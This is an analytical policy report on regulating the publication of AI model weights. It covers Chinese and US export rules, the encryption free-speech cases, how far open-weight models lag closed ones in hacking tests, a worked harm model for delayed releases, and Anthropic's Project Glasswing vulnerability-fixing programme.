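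The draft's most important provisions for published weights would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Together, they suggest that a developer would need permission to publish a listed technology for the first time, though through a simpler procedure, and that everyone else could then use and share what was published. In the United States, by contrast, publishing material itself takes it out of the regulations.

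| Act | US rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | US order of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending private weights abroad | Licence above the threshold, with exceptions | Licence | Permission or a ban, for listed technologies |
| Letting foreigners use the model online | No new licence | Licence | Exempt for some services |
| Publishing the weights | No licence | Not in question, as both models were closed | Simplified licence |
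| Passing on weights already public | No licence | Not in question | Exempt |

The effect of the simplified licence would depend on how the ministries used it. If they approved nearly every application within days, Chinese models would keep appearing much as they do now. If they held back the strongest models, substitutes would come from China only as long as the Chinese government allowed it, and the main argument against US restrictions would be somewhat weaker.

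The consultation closed on 15 November. News reports up to early December show no final version of the AI entries, so it is uncertain whether the provisions on open-source exports will be kept. EconoTimes reports that some transfers have had to be registered in advance since 16 October. The government has also introduced export controls on a related technology. TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that exporters of certain legged robots, and of their components, software and related technology, will need licences from 29 December.

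### What the encryption rulings decided

If Commerce or Congress required a licence to publish weights, a developer could challenge the requirement on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department said he needed a licence, and Bernstein sued. In May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals court panel ruled for him. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior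 restraint, meaning the government was stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. The dissenting judge thought source code was far more functional than expressive, because it mainly controls computers.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code in print, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. The court did not strike down the export rules, which the government had just relaxed, but sent the case back for a lower court to consider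 the new version.

Neither ruling protects developers of AI models as much as people often suppose. The opinion in Bernstein's case is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government changed its rules before that panel could decide. The judges had also stressed that much software is not expressive, and they left open whether their reasoning applied to object code, the form of a program that machines run and people can hardly read. Junger's case remains a precedent in four states, but it establishes only that source code has some protection. How much the old controls held back encryption in practice is a separate question that depends on what programmers abroad could already write.

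In a third case, in 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges said code can qualify as speech even if few people can read it, and remarked that a novel written in ones and zeros would be protected like any other. But the order targeted what the program did when somebody ran it, and the government needed less justification for restricting that than for suppressing an idea.

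### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that humans use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A programmer can follow Bernstein's idea by reading Snuffle line by line, but a person learns almost nothing from reading several hundred billion numbers, which nobody chose one by one to make a point. Both encryption rulings relied on programmers communicating through code, and people communicate much less through weights.

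Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, has also published the opposite argument, that language models have a claim to protection as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity and are built from enormous amounts of human writing. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a restriction and use the least restrictive means. A general ban on publishing weights would then be very hard to defend, though the government could still regulate AI.

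Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. Barthold also argues that it protects a company's choices in selecting training data and shaping a model's guardrails, much as it protects a newspaper's editorial choices. A developer could try to extend this argument to weights, because they store those choices. But Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* questions whether outputs are protected. ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so its answer is hard to see as a message from one human to another. The article still accepts that regulating weights may raise some First Amendment issues.

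Researchers learn from weights by examining models with specialised software, and a developer may publish weights mainly for that purpose. This is probably the best argument for protecting a particular release as speech, such as a small model that accompanies a scientific paper. It is less persuasive for a commercial model that millions of people download to run. Laboratories also learn a lot from virus samples, but nobody concludes that mailing the samples is speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats the question as one of function versus expression.

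The reasoning of the encryption cases seems to favor the view that weights alone are not speech, but a licensing scheme might still be unconstitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. These conclusions may be consistent because a release normally includes code, instructions and a technical paper as well as weights. A rule that delayed the whole release would delay speech, even if a rule limited to the weights would not.

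If courts did protect weights to some degree and applied the test from Junger's case, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that the harm it feared was real and that the restriction would directly and materially reduce it. A court would examine much the same evidence as a regulator judging marginal risk. If a misuser could download an equally capable Chinese model, the government would struggle to show that stopping a US developer from publishing reduced the harm. Its case would be much stronger for a model well ahead of everything already published, particularly if a delay gave defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model could find.

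### How a licence could survive a challenge

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible, because a government that assumed weights were not speech might lose its whole licensing system when it was needed if a court later disagreed.

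Older film censorship cases indicate what such protections involve. A censor must decide within a short, fixed period. To forbid a film, it must quickly go to court and prove its case, rather than leave the filmmaker to sue. The judges who ruled for Bernstein found the encryption rules defective by this standard because officials had too much discretion, appeals had no deadline, and no court could review the result.

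For weights, the same protections would require published criteria, a decision within weeks, written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge. With that deadline, a licensing agency could not hold a model back for a year because it was still unsure, and it would have to produce evidence of danger before anyone had misused the model. A temporary hold while security companies repaired known weaknesses would fit these requirements much better than an indefinite ban.

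Present export law is poorly suited to such a system. The 2018 act exempts export licensing from the statute under which US courts ordinarily review agencies' decisions, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. The June order was sent by private letter, took effect at once and rested on evidence the public never saw. If Commerce used the same method to stop a developer from publishing weights, the developer could make much of the argument that succeeded for Bernstein.

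## How soon does an equivalent model appear anyway?

A court reviewing a ban on publication would need to know how long the banned model was likely to stay ahead of models that anyone can download. Open-weight models match the capabilities of closed models after a lag of two to ten months, according to most estimates from 2026.

Some people think capabilities will spread regardless, so a delay of a few months hardly justifies a law. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has issued a call to action on AI-assisted hacking. An article in Lawfare interprets it as a sign that the alliance no longer believes anyone can keep these capabilities limited to well-meaning users. The article also argues for this view, on the grounds that freely available models have become extremely useful for attacking computer systems.

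### What the British tests found

The best evidence for this view comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

One part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually take an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other part, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

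GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. It did about as well on the narrow tasks, at every level of difficulty, as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On the network, it got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

The figure of 4 to 7 months describes the best open-weight model, and other open-weight models can be much further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the leaders even at release.

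The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help a lot if success is partly luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

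AISI cautions that its simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It trusts the network comparison less because it had fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it was bad at hacking or bad at long projects. Finally, it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

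The most important limitation is that the open-weight models had caught up only with closed models from February or earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match these newer models.

### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

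Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a hacking test, and did so in three of ten runs. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI had therefore nearly caught up, but GPT-5.5's weights are also closed.

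Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in late July. Less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 also completed the attack, but in only one of ten runs. AISI tested it together with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. By then, two closed models were completing the attack in six or seven runs out of ten.

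The difference was greater when the testers gave the models known flaws in the Chrome browser and told them to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. The leading models wrote the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any command on the victim's machine, for 20 of 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 wrote none of that kind. So open-weight models caught up in under four months if one success counts as a match, but had not yet caught up if a match means attacking reliably.

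Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in September, was much better at exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has a commercial interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a separate index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier, in February or March. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but somewhat less of it.

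The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Mythos 5, from June, is one of the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department briefly restricted. AISI tested the models on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones, and Faisal (2026) reports the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside with no password, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, for about $42, and Mythos 5 never did. Neither broke into the third network, which had no known weakness, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had done so in every completed run.

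With so few runs, three successes against two shows only that the models are roughly equal. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published its weights in November. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at attacking networks as Mythos Preview, as one would expect of a later model, open-weight models matched Mythos Preview at this within about seven months. They may still be behind at writing exploits, which AISI did not test this time. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights.

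### Why the estimates differ

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last day when the best closed model was not clearly better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first closed model with an equal or higher score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long each task would take a person. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with the closed models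 most like it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
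| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts a statistical near-tie as a match. If it required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

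The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka's figure of 64 days was correct on 4 November, but by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better model. A lag measured on release day also reflects only the newest capability that a model matches. On the same index, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed the level that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached in June. If no other open-weight model reached that level first, the wait for it was nearly five months.

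Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI suspects open-weight developers work harder at raising scores on public tests, which would explain why the lag roughly doubles on private ones. A test can also become too easy to show a difference between models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar on hacking benchmarks that both had nearly mastered, but harder tests later showed a large gap in their ability to write exploits.

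A model's lag behind the leaders can be smaller or larger in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in hacking than overall, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the reverse for open-weight models in 2026. The difference may come from what each developer chose to train for. A regulator worried about one type of misuse should use a test of that capability rather than a general average.

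All these measurements start when a developer releases or announces a closed model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the leading developer's real head start is longer than the measured lag, and it can use the extra months to prepare defences even without a law.

The sources also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from three months, for 2023 to October 2025, to four months in early 2026. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But such extrapolations have a poor record.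 Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

### How a capability spreads

Another developer can train an equivalent model independently, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Sometimes a developer can do this by improving a model it already has. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, in which developers train an existing model further, for example by rewarding it when its code works. A ban on publishing weights does not stop a company with its own base model, chips and staff from doing this. It would slow groups that cannot afford to train a base model and rely on someone else's published weights. These groups could still use GLM-5.2, which is already public, but a ban could deny them a better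 starting point.

Training a model to a given level of performance also becomes cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), attribute this to better chips and better algorithms. As the cost falls, more organisations can afford to reach that level, an outcome the paper calls the access effect. If the cost fell to a third each year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $11 million two years later and about $1.2 million after four.

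The same progress lets the biggest spenders do more with their money, so they usually reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead even while older capabilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the performance effect. It explains how the lag can stay roughly constant for years while dangerous capabilities reach more and more people. Matching an older model's capabilities also takes less hardware over time. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of at most a year earlier. A ban on publishing weights would not stop chips from improving. It would slow the improvement of algorithms somewhat, since researchers use published models to test new methods, but they could still publish the methods themselves.

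A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a great many questions. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.AI did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. Both supposed sources were closed models, so a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented any copying. Keeping weights private does make distillation harder, because the developer can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions and close their accounts, while someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows without anyone noticing.

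Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few examples to learn from. If so, the refusals and filters on closed models slow the spread of the most dangerous skills as well as blocking individual users. This protection has limits, since Z.AI attributes GLM-5.3's gains to its own further training.

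The last route is theft, which gives the thief the original model with no lag. A ban on publication leaves this risk in place and may make a stolen copy more valuable, because nobody can get one legally. Only better security at the developer reduces the risk. An intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, while a criminal might sell copies or post the files online.

### The few companies that decide

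An organisation can obtain an equivalent model by any of these routes, but the model becomes open-weight only when somebody releases the weights. The measured lag therefore depends on when a developer decides to publish as well as how long the model takes to build. OpenAI had a near-equivalent of Mythos Preview within weeks but keeps its best models closed, and if every developer had done the same, the lag would have continued indefinitely.

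Developers already affect the lag by choosing when to publish weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.AI ended up holding them back for three. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for a week and a half before publishing the weights. A company can also stop publishing the weights of its best models. Alibaba has released many open-weight Qwen models, but Epoch AI's data list its larger Qwen3-Max as available only through an API.

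Few companies now publish the weights of models near the frontier. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of the most important open-weight releases. Those from 2023 to 2025 came from eight developers, including Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The four listed for February to August 2026 (GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) all came from Z.AI or Moonshot.

If just those two stopped publishing, other developers would partly fill the gap. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro had just overtaken models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta, among others. Alibaba could resume publishing its larger models. Amazon released the best US open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December.

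Amazon's Ergo provides a rough estimate of what the lag would be without Chinese models. On 3 December, by Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If China had published nothing and Amazon had still built Ergo, the lag that day would have been about six months instead of three. It would have been longer before Ergo came out, and longer still if Amazon had learned from Chinese models to build it. So even if every Chinese publisher withdrew, the lag might only double, as long as US companies continued to publish.

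A short lag greatly weakens the case for a single developer withholding its weights. At the current pace, even a US company that withholds a frontier model delays an open equivalent by perhaps only four to seven months. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. These estimates don't cover what defenders could do during the delay.

We can learn very little from the same figures about a restriction that applied to all the leading publishers, because nobody has observed one. Such a rule would not stop rivals from building equivalent models, and each additional company with one would be another target for thieves. But people without the money to train a model or the skill to steal one would have to wait for a leak or for a developer outside the rule to publish one, and nobody knows whether that would take one year or five.

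Companies may also publish less for financial reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. A developer that spends billions on a model may decide it can't afford to give the model away. The lag would then grow without any ban, and a regulator who compared the lag before and after a new rule could easily give the rule too much credit.

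At the end of 2026, a rule meant to keep models as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro private would have to bind about seven companies: Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi in China, and Meta and Amazon in the United States. If training costs keep falling as Pilz, Heim and Brown describe, many more organisations will be able to build such a model within a few years, and the rule would have to bind them too.

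## How much harm can a delay or a smaller group of users prevent?

If one developer withholds the weights of a frontier model, an open-weight equivalent will probably appear within four to seven months anyway. How much harm the delay prevents depends on how many people would have misused the model in those months, how many of them had another tool that was just as good, and what defenders did in the meantime. A short formula combines these factors:

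H = Σ (Nₜ × sₜ × hₜ)

H is the total expected harm. For each month t, N is the number of attempts at some type of misuse, s is the share of those attempts that use the model or an equal substitute, and h is the average harm per attempt in that share. Σ means the sum over all months. For simplicity, attempts that use neither the model nor an equal substitute count as harmless.

A delay lowers s for the first few months. A lasting limit on who may use the model keeps s lower for as long as the limit works. Better defences lower h.

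### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose misusers make 100 attempts a month for 24 months, and each attempt in the first month does one unit of harm. Defenders fix weaknesses, which cuts the harm per attempt by 10% each month. If the developer publishes the model immediately and all the misusers use it, the harm is 100 units in the first month, 90 in the second, 81 in the third, and about 920 over the two years.

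If nobody has a substitute, waiting five months prevents the harm from the first five months and leaves about 511 units. Harm falls by about 44%, although the delay covers only 21% of the period, because the targets are weakest in those months.

If 70% of misusers have an equal substitute from the start, the delay stops only 30 attempts a month and reduces harm by about 13%.

If defences never improve, the delay prevents 500 of 2,400 units of harm, or 21%. That share shrinks over longer periods, falling to 4% over ten years. If defences improve and there are no substitutes, the delay still prevents 41% of the harm over ten years.

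Defenders may also start work only when the attacks begin. In that case, the delay mostly postpones the harm, and harm within the two years falls by just 6%.

| Assumptions | Release at once | Release after 5 months | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences improve from the start, no substitutes | 920 | 511 | 44% |
| Defences improve from the start, 70% have a substitute | 920 | 797 | 13% |
| Defences never improve, no substitutes | 2,400 | 1,900 | 21% |
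| Defences improve only after release, no substitutes | 920 | 865 | 6% |

A delay prevents the most harm when defenders use the time to prepare and few misusers have a substitute for the withheld model. When both conditions hold, it prevents about seven times as much harm as when defenders wait for the first attack before preparing.

The example also assumes that people who cannot get the model give up on the attempts they would have made during the delay, but some would wait for the release. If all 500 postponed attempts took place in the first month after release, the reduction in the first row would be 12% instead of 44%.

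### A smaller group of users

A restriction might also permanently reduce the number of people who misuse a model. Suppose it prevents 90 of the 100 attempts each month. If all attempts do equal harm, harm falls by 90%. But if the people who get around the restriction are more capable, and each of their attempts does eleven times as much harm as a prevented attempt would have done, harm falls by only 45%, about the same as in the first row of the table.

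For pandemics, the main concern is whether anyone succeeds. Suppose 20 groups try to release a pandemic virus, each with a 5% chance of success (these numbers are also invented). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a short delay prevents five of the attempts but defences don't improve, the chance is still about 54%. If a lasting restriction prevents 18 of them, it drops to about 10%.

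### Toner's case for adaptation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should not aim to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely. Her main reason is the access effect, the falling cost of matching an existing AI capability. Toner estimates that AI that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can track the few companies able to train the best current models, but a terrorist needs only a model that can do a particular task, such as helping a novice hack a power grid.

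A government would have to control more people and machines each year to keep such a capability out of reach. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains a little uranium.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and attributes what success they had to the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it hinders good uses as well as bad ones.

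Toner instead proposes treating the time before a capability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer starts when experts can clearly see the capability coming, possibly before any model has it. Better forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer, as can temporarily delaying open releases. Toner supports limited delays and considers the existing lag valuable.

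Toner's examples of preparation include helping power and water operators improve their security, and building each new model's abilities into common security software before open-weight models gain the same abilities. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. Much of this preparation doesn't require AI. In the formula, Toner expects s to rise whatever governments do and would put most of the effort into lowering h.

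Toner admits that this may fail. The buffer could be too short, or infrastructure operators could find it too hard to change how they work. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already available much better at hacking, leaving defenders no buffer.

### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that states can deter one another with threats, but terrorists are much less predictable, so governments must limit what terrorists can do.

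Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think attackers have the advantage in the two areas that worry them most, biological attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a virus, and the virus spreads by itself in the meantime. Power grids and water systems suffer from "patch lag", meaning known flaws stay open for years or even decades. The operator may be unable to shut the system down for an update, or the company that wrote the software may have gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. They accept that patch lag is a much smaller problem for software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser.

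Their plan has three parts:

- Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium.
- Developers would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. The plan does not try to keep out the most capable states, because that would take years and drive away foreign researchers.
- Companies that offer models as a service would use filters, monitoring and identity checks.

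They propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models that match expert virologists. They say that publishing weights can help safety research, and they do not oppose it in general. They want developers to weigh the risks and benefits of each release, with independent testing beforehand if a model might help people build weapons of mass destruction.

### Where the two sides agree

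Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in the April 2025 revision of their paper that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Like Toner, they would therefore hold back a dangerous model for a while and use the time to prepare, although she describes them as wanting to stop the spread of such models indefinitely. Both sides mention protecting infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment.

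Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with Toner about how long a restriction can work and how intrusive it should be. The three want chips that report their location and stop working if they are smuggled. Toner doubts that this would stop terrorists, who might need only eight chips in a basement, though it might help governments verify agreements about much larger systems.

Each side has identified a serious problem with the other's plan. If patch lag is as bad as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say, a buffer of a few months will do little for a water plant that takes years to update. If the cost of a capability falls as fast as Toner says, a restriction won't last long enough for the plant to update either. Both could be right, in which case the plant would be exposed under either plan.

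People also may not prepare at all before something goes wrong. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that a lead of about six months gives time for warnings and preparation, but argues that the public resents paying to prepare for a threat and then overreacts after the first disaster. This is the case in the last row of the table, where a delay achieves least. The post expresses little concern about this for hacking, because it expects the first serious attacks to be survivable and governments to act soon afterwards. It concedes that biological attacks are so rare that a very large one might happen before any smaller one has served as a warning.

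### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of how defenders use a preparation window, the part of the lag in which they can fix weaknesses. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, would use the model to find flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

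In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, two open-weight models with comparable hacking skills, came out sooner, after three and five months respectively.

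The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

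Nobody outside these companies can tell what proportion of the flaws they have fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that partners can repair their own products without announcing it.

More information is public about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this code with its models and hires six security firms to check many of the results. Maintainers then receive a report and decide whether and how to fix the problem. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

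| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |

The number of fixes grew more than sixfold, though a fix protects only the people who install it. Two days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, maintainers still had about 4,460 reports without a known fix. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but fewer than a third of those had reached maintainers.

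### Disputes about the count

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Both VulnCheck's count of 217 and Anthropic's count of 629 come from Anthropic's records. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in a public ledger, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report.

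The larger number, which counts the flaws maintainers have fixed, matters for security, and it has kept rising. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 fixed flaws in early September, about 208 more than two months earlier.

VulnCheck is more persuasive about the quality of the reports. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real, but those firms reviewed only 17% of all findings. The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for all the findings.

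The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. The backlog is therefore probably less dangerous than its size suggests, but checking it takes time that maintainers could spend on serious flaws.

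Waiting to report a flaw can also do harm. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover the same flaw, and by November the ledger listed more than 1,650 duplicates. If a defender finds the flaw, it gets fixed without Glasswing's help, but if an attacker does, the delay in reporting it has left people exposed.

### Why fixing was slow

Human labour was the main constraint on reviewing and fixing flaws. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By October, its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, which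 alone takes up three months of a five-month delay.

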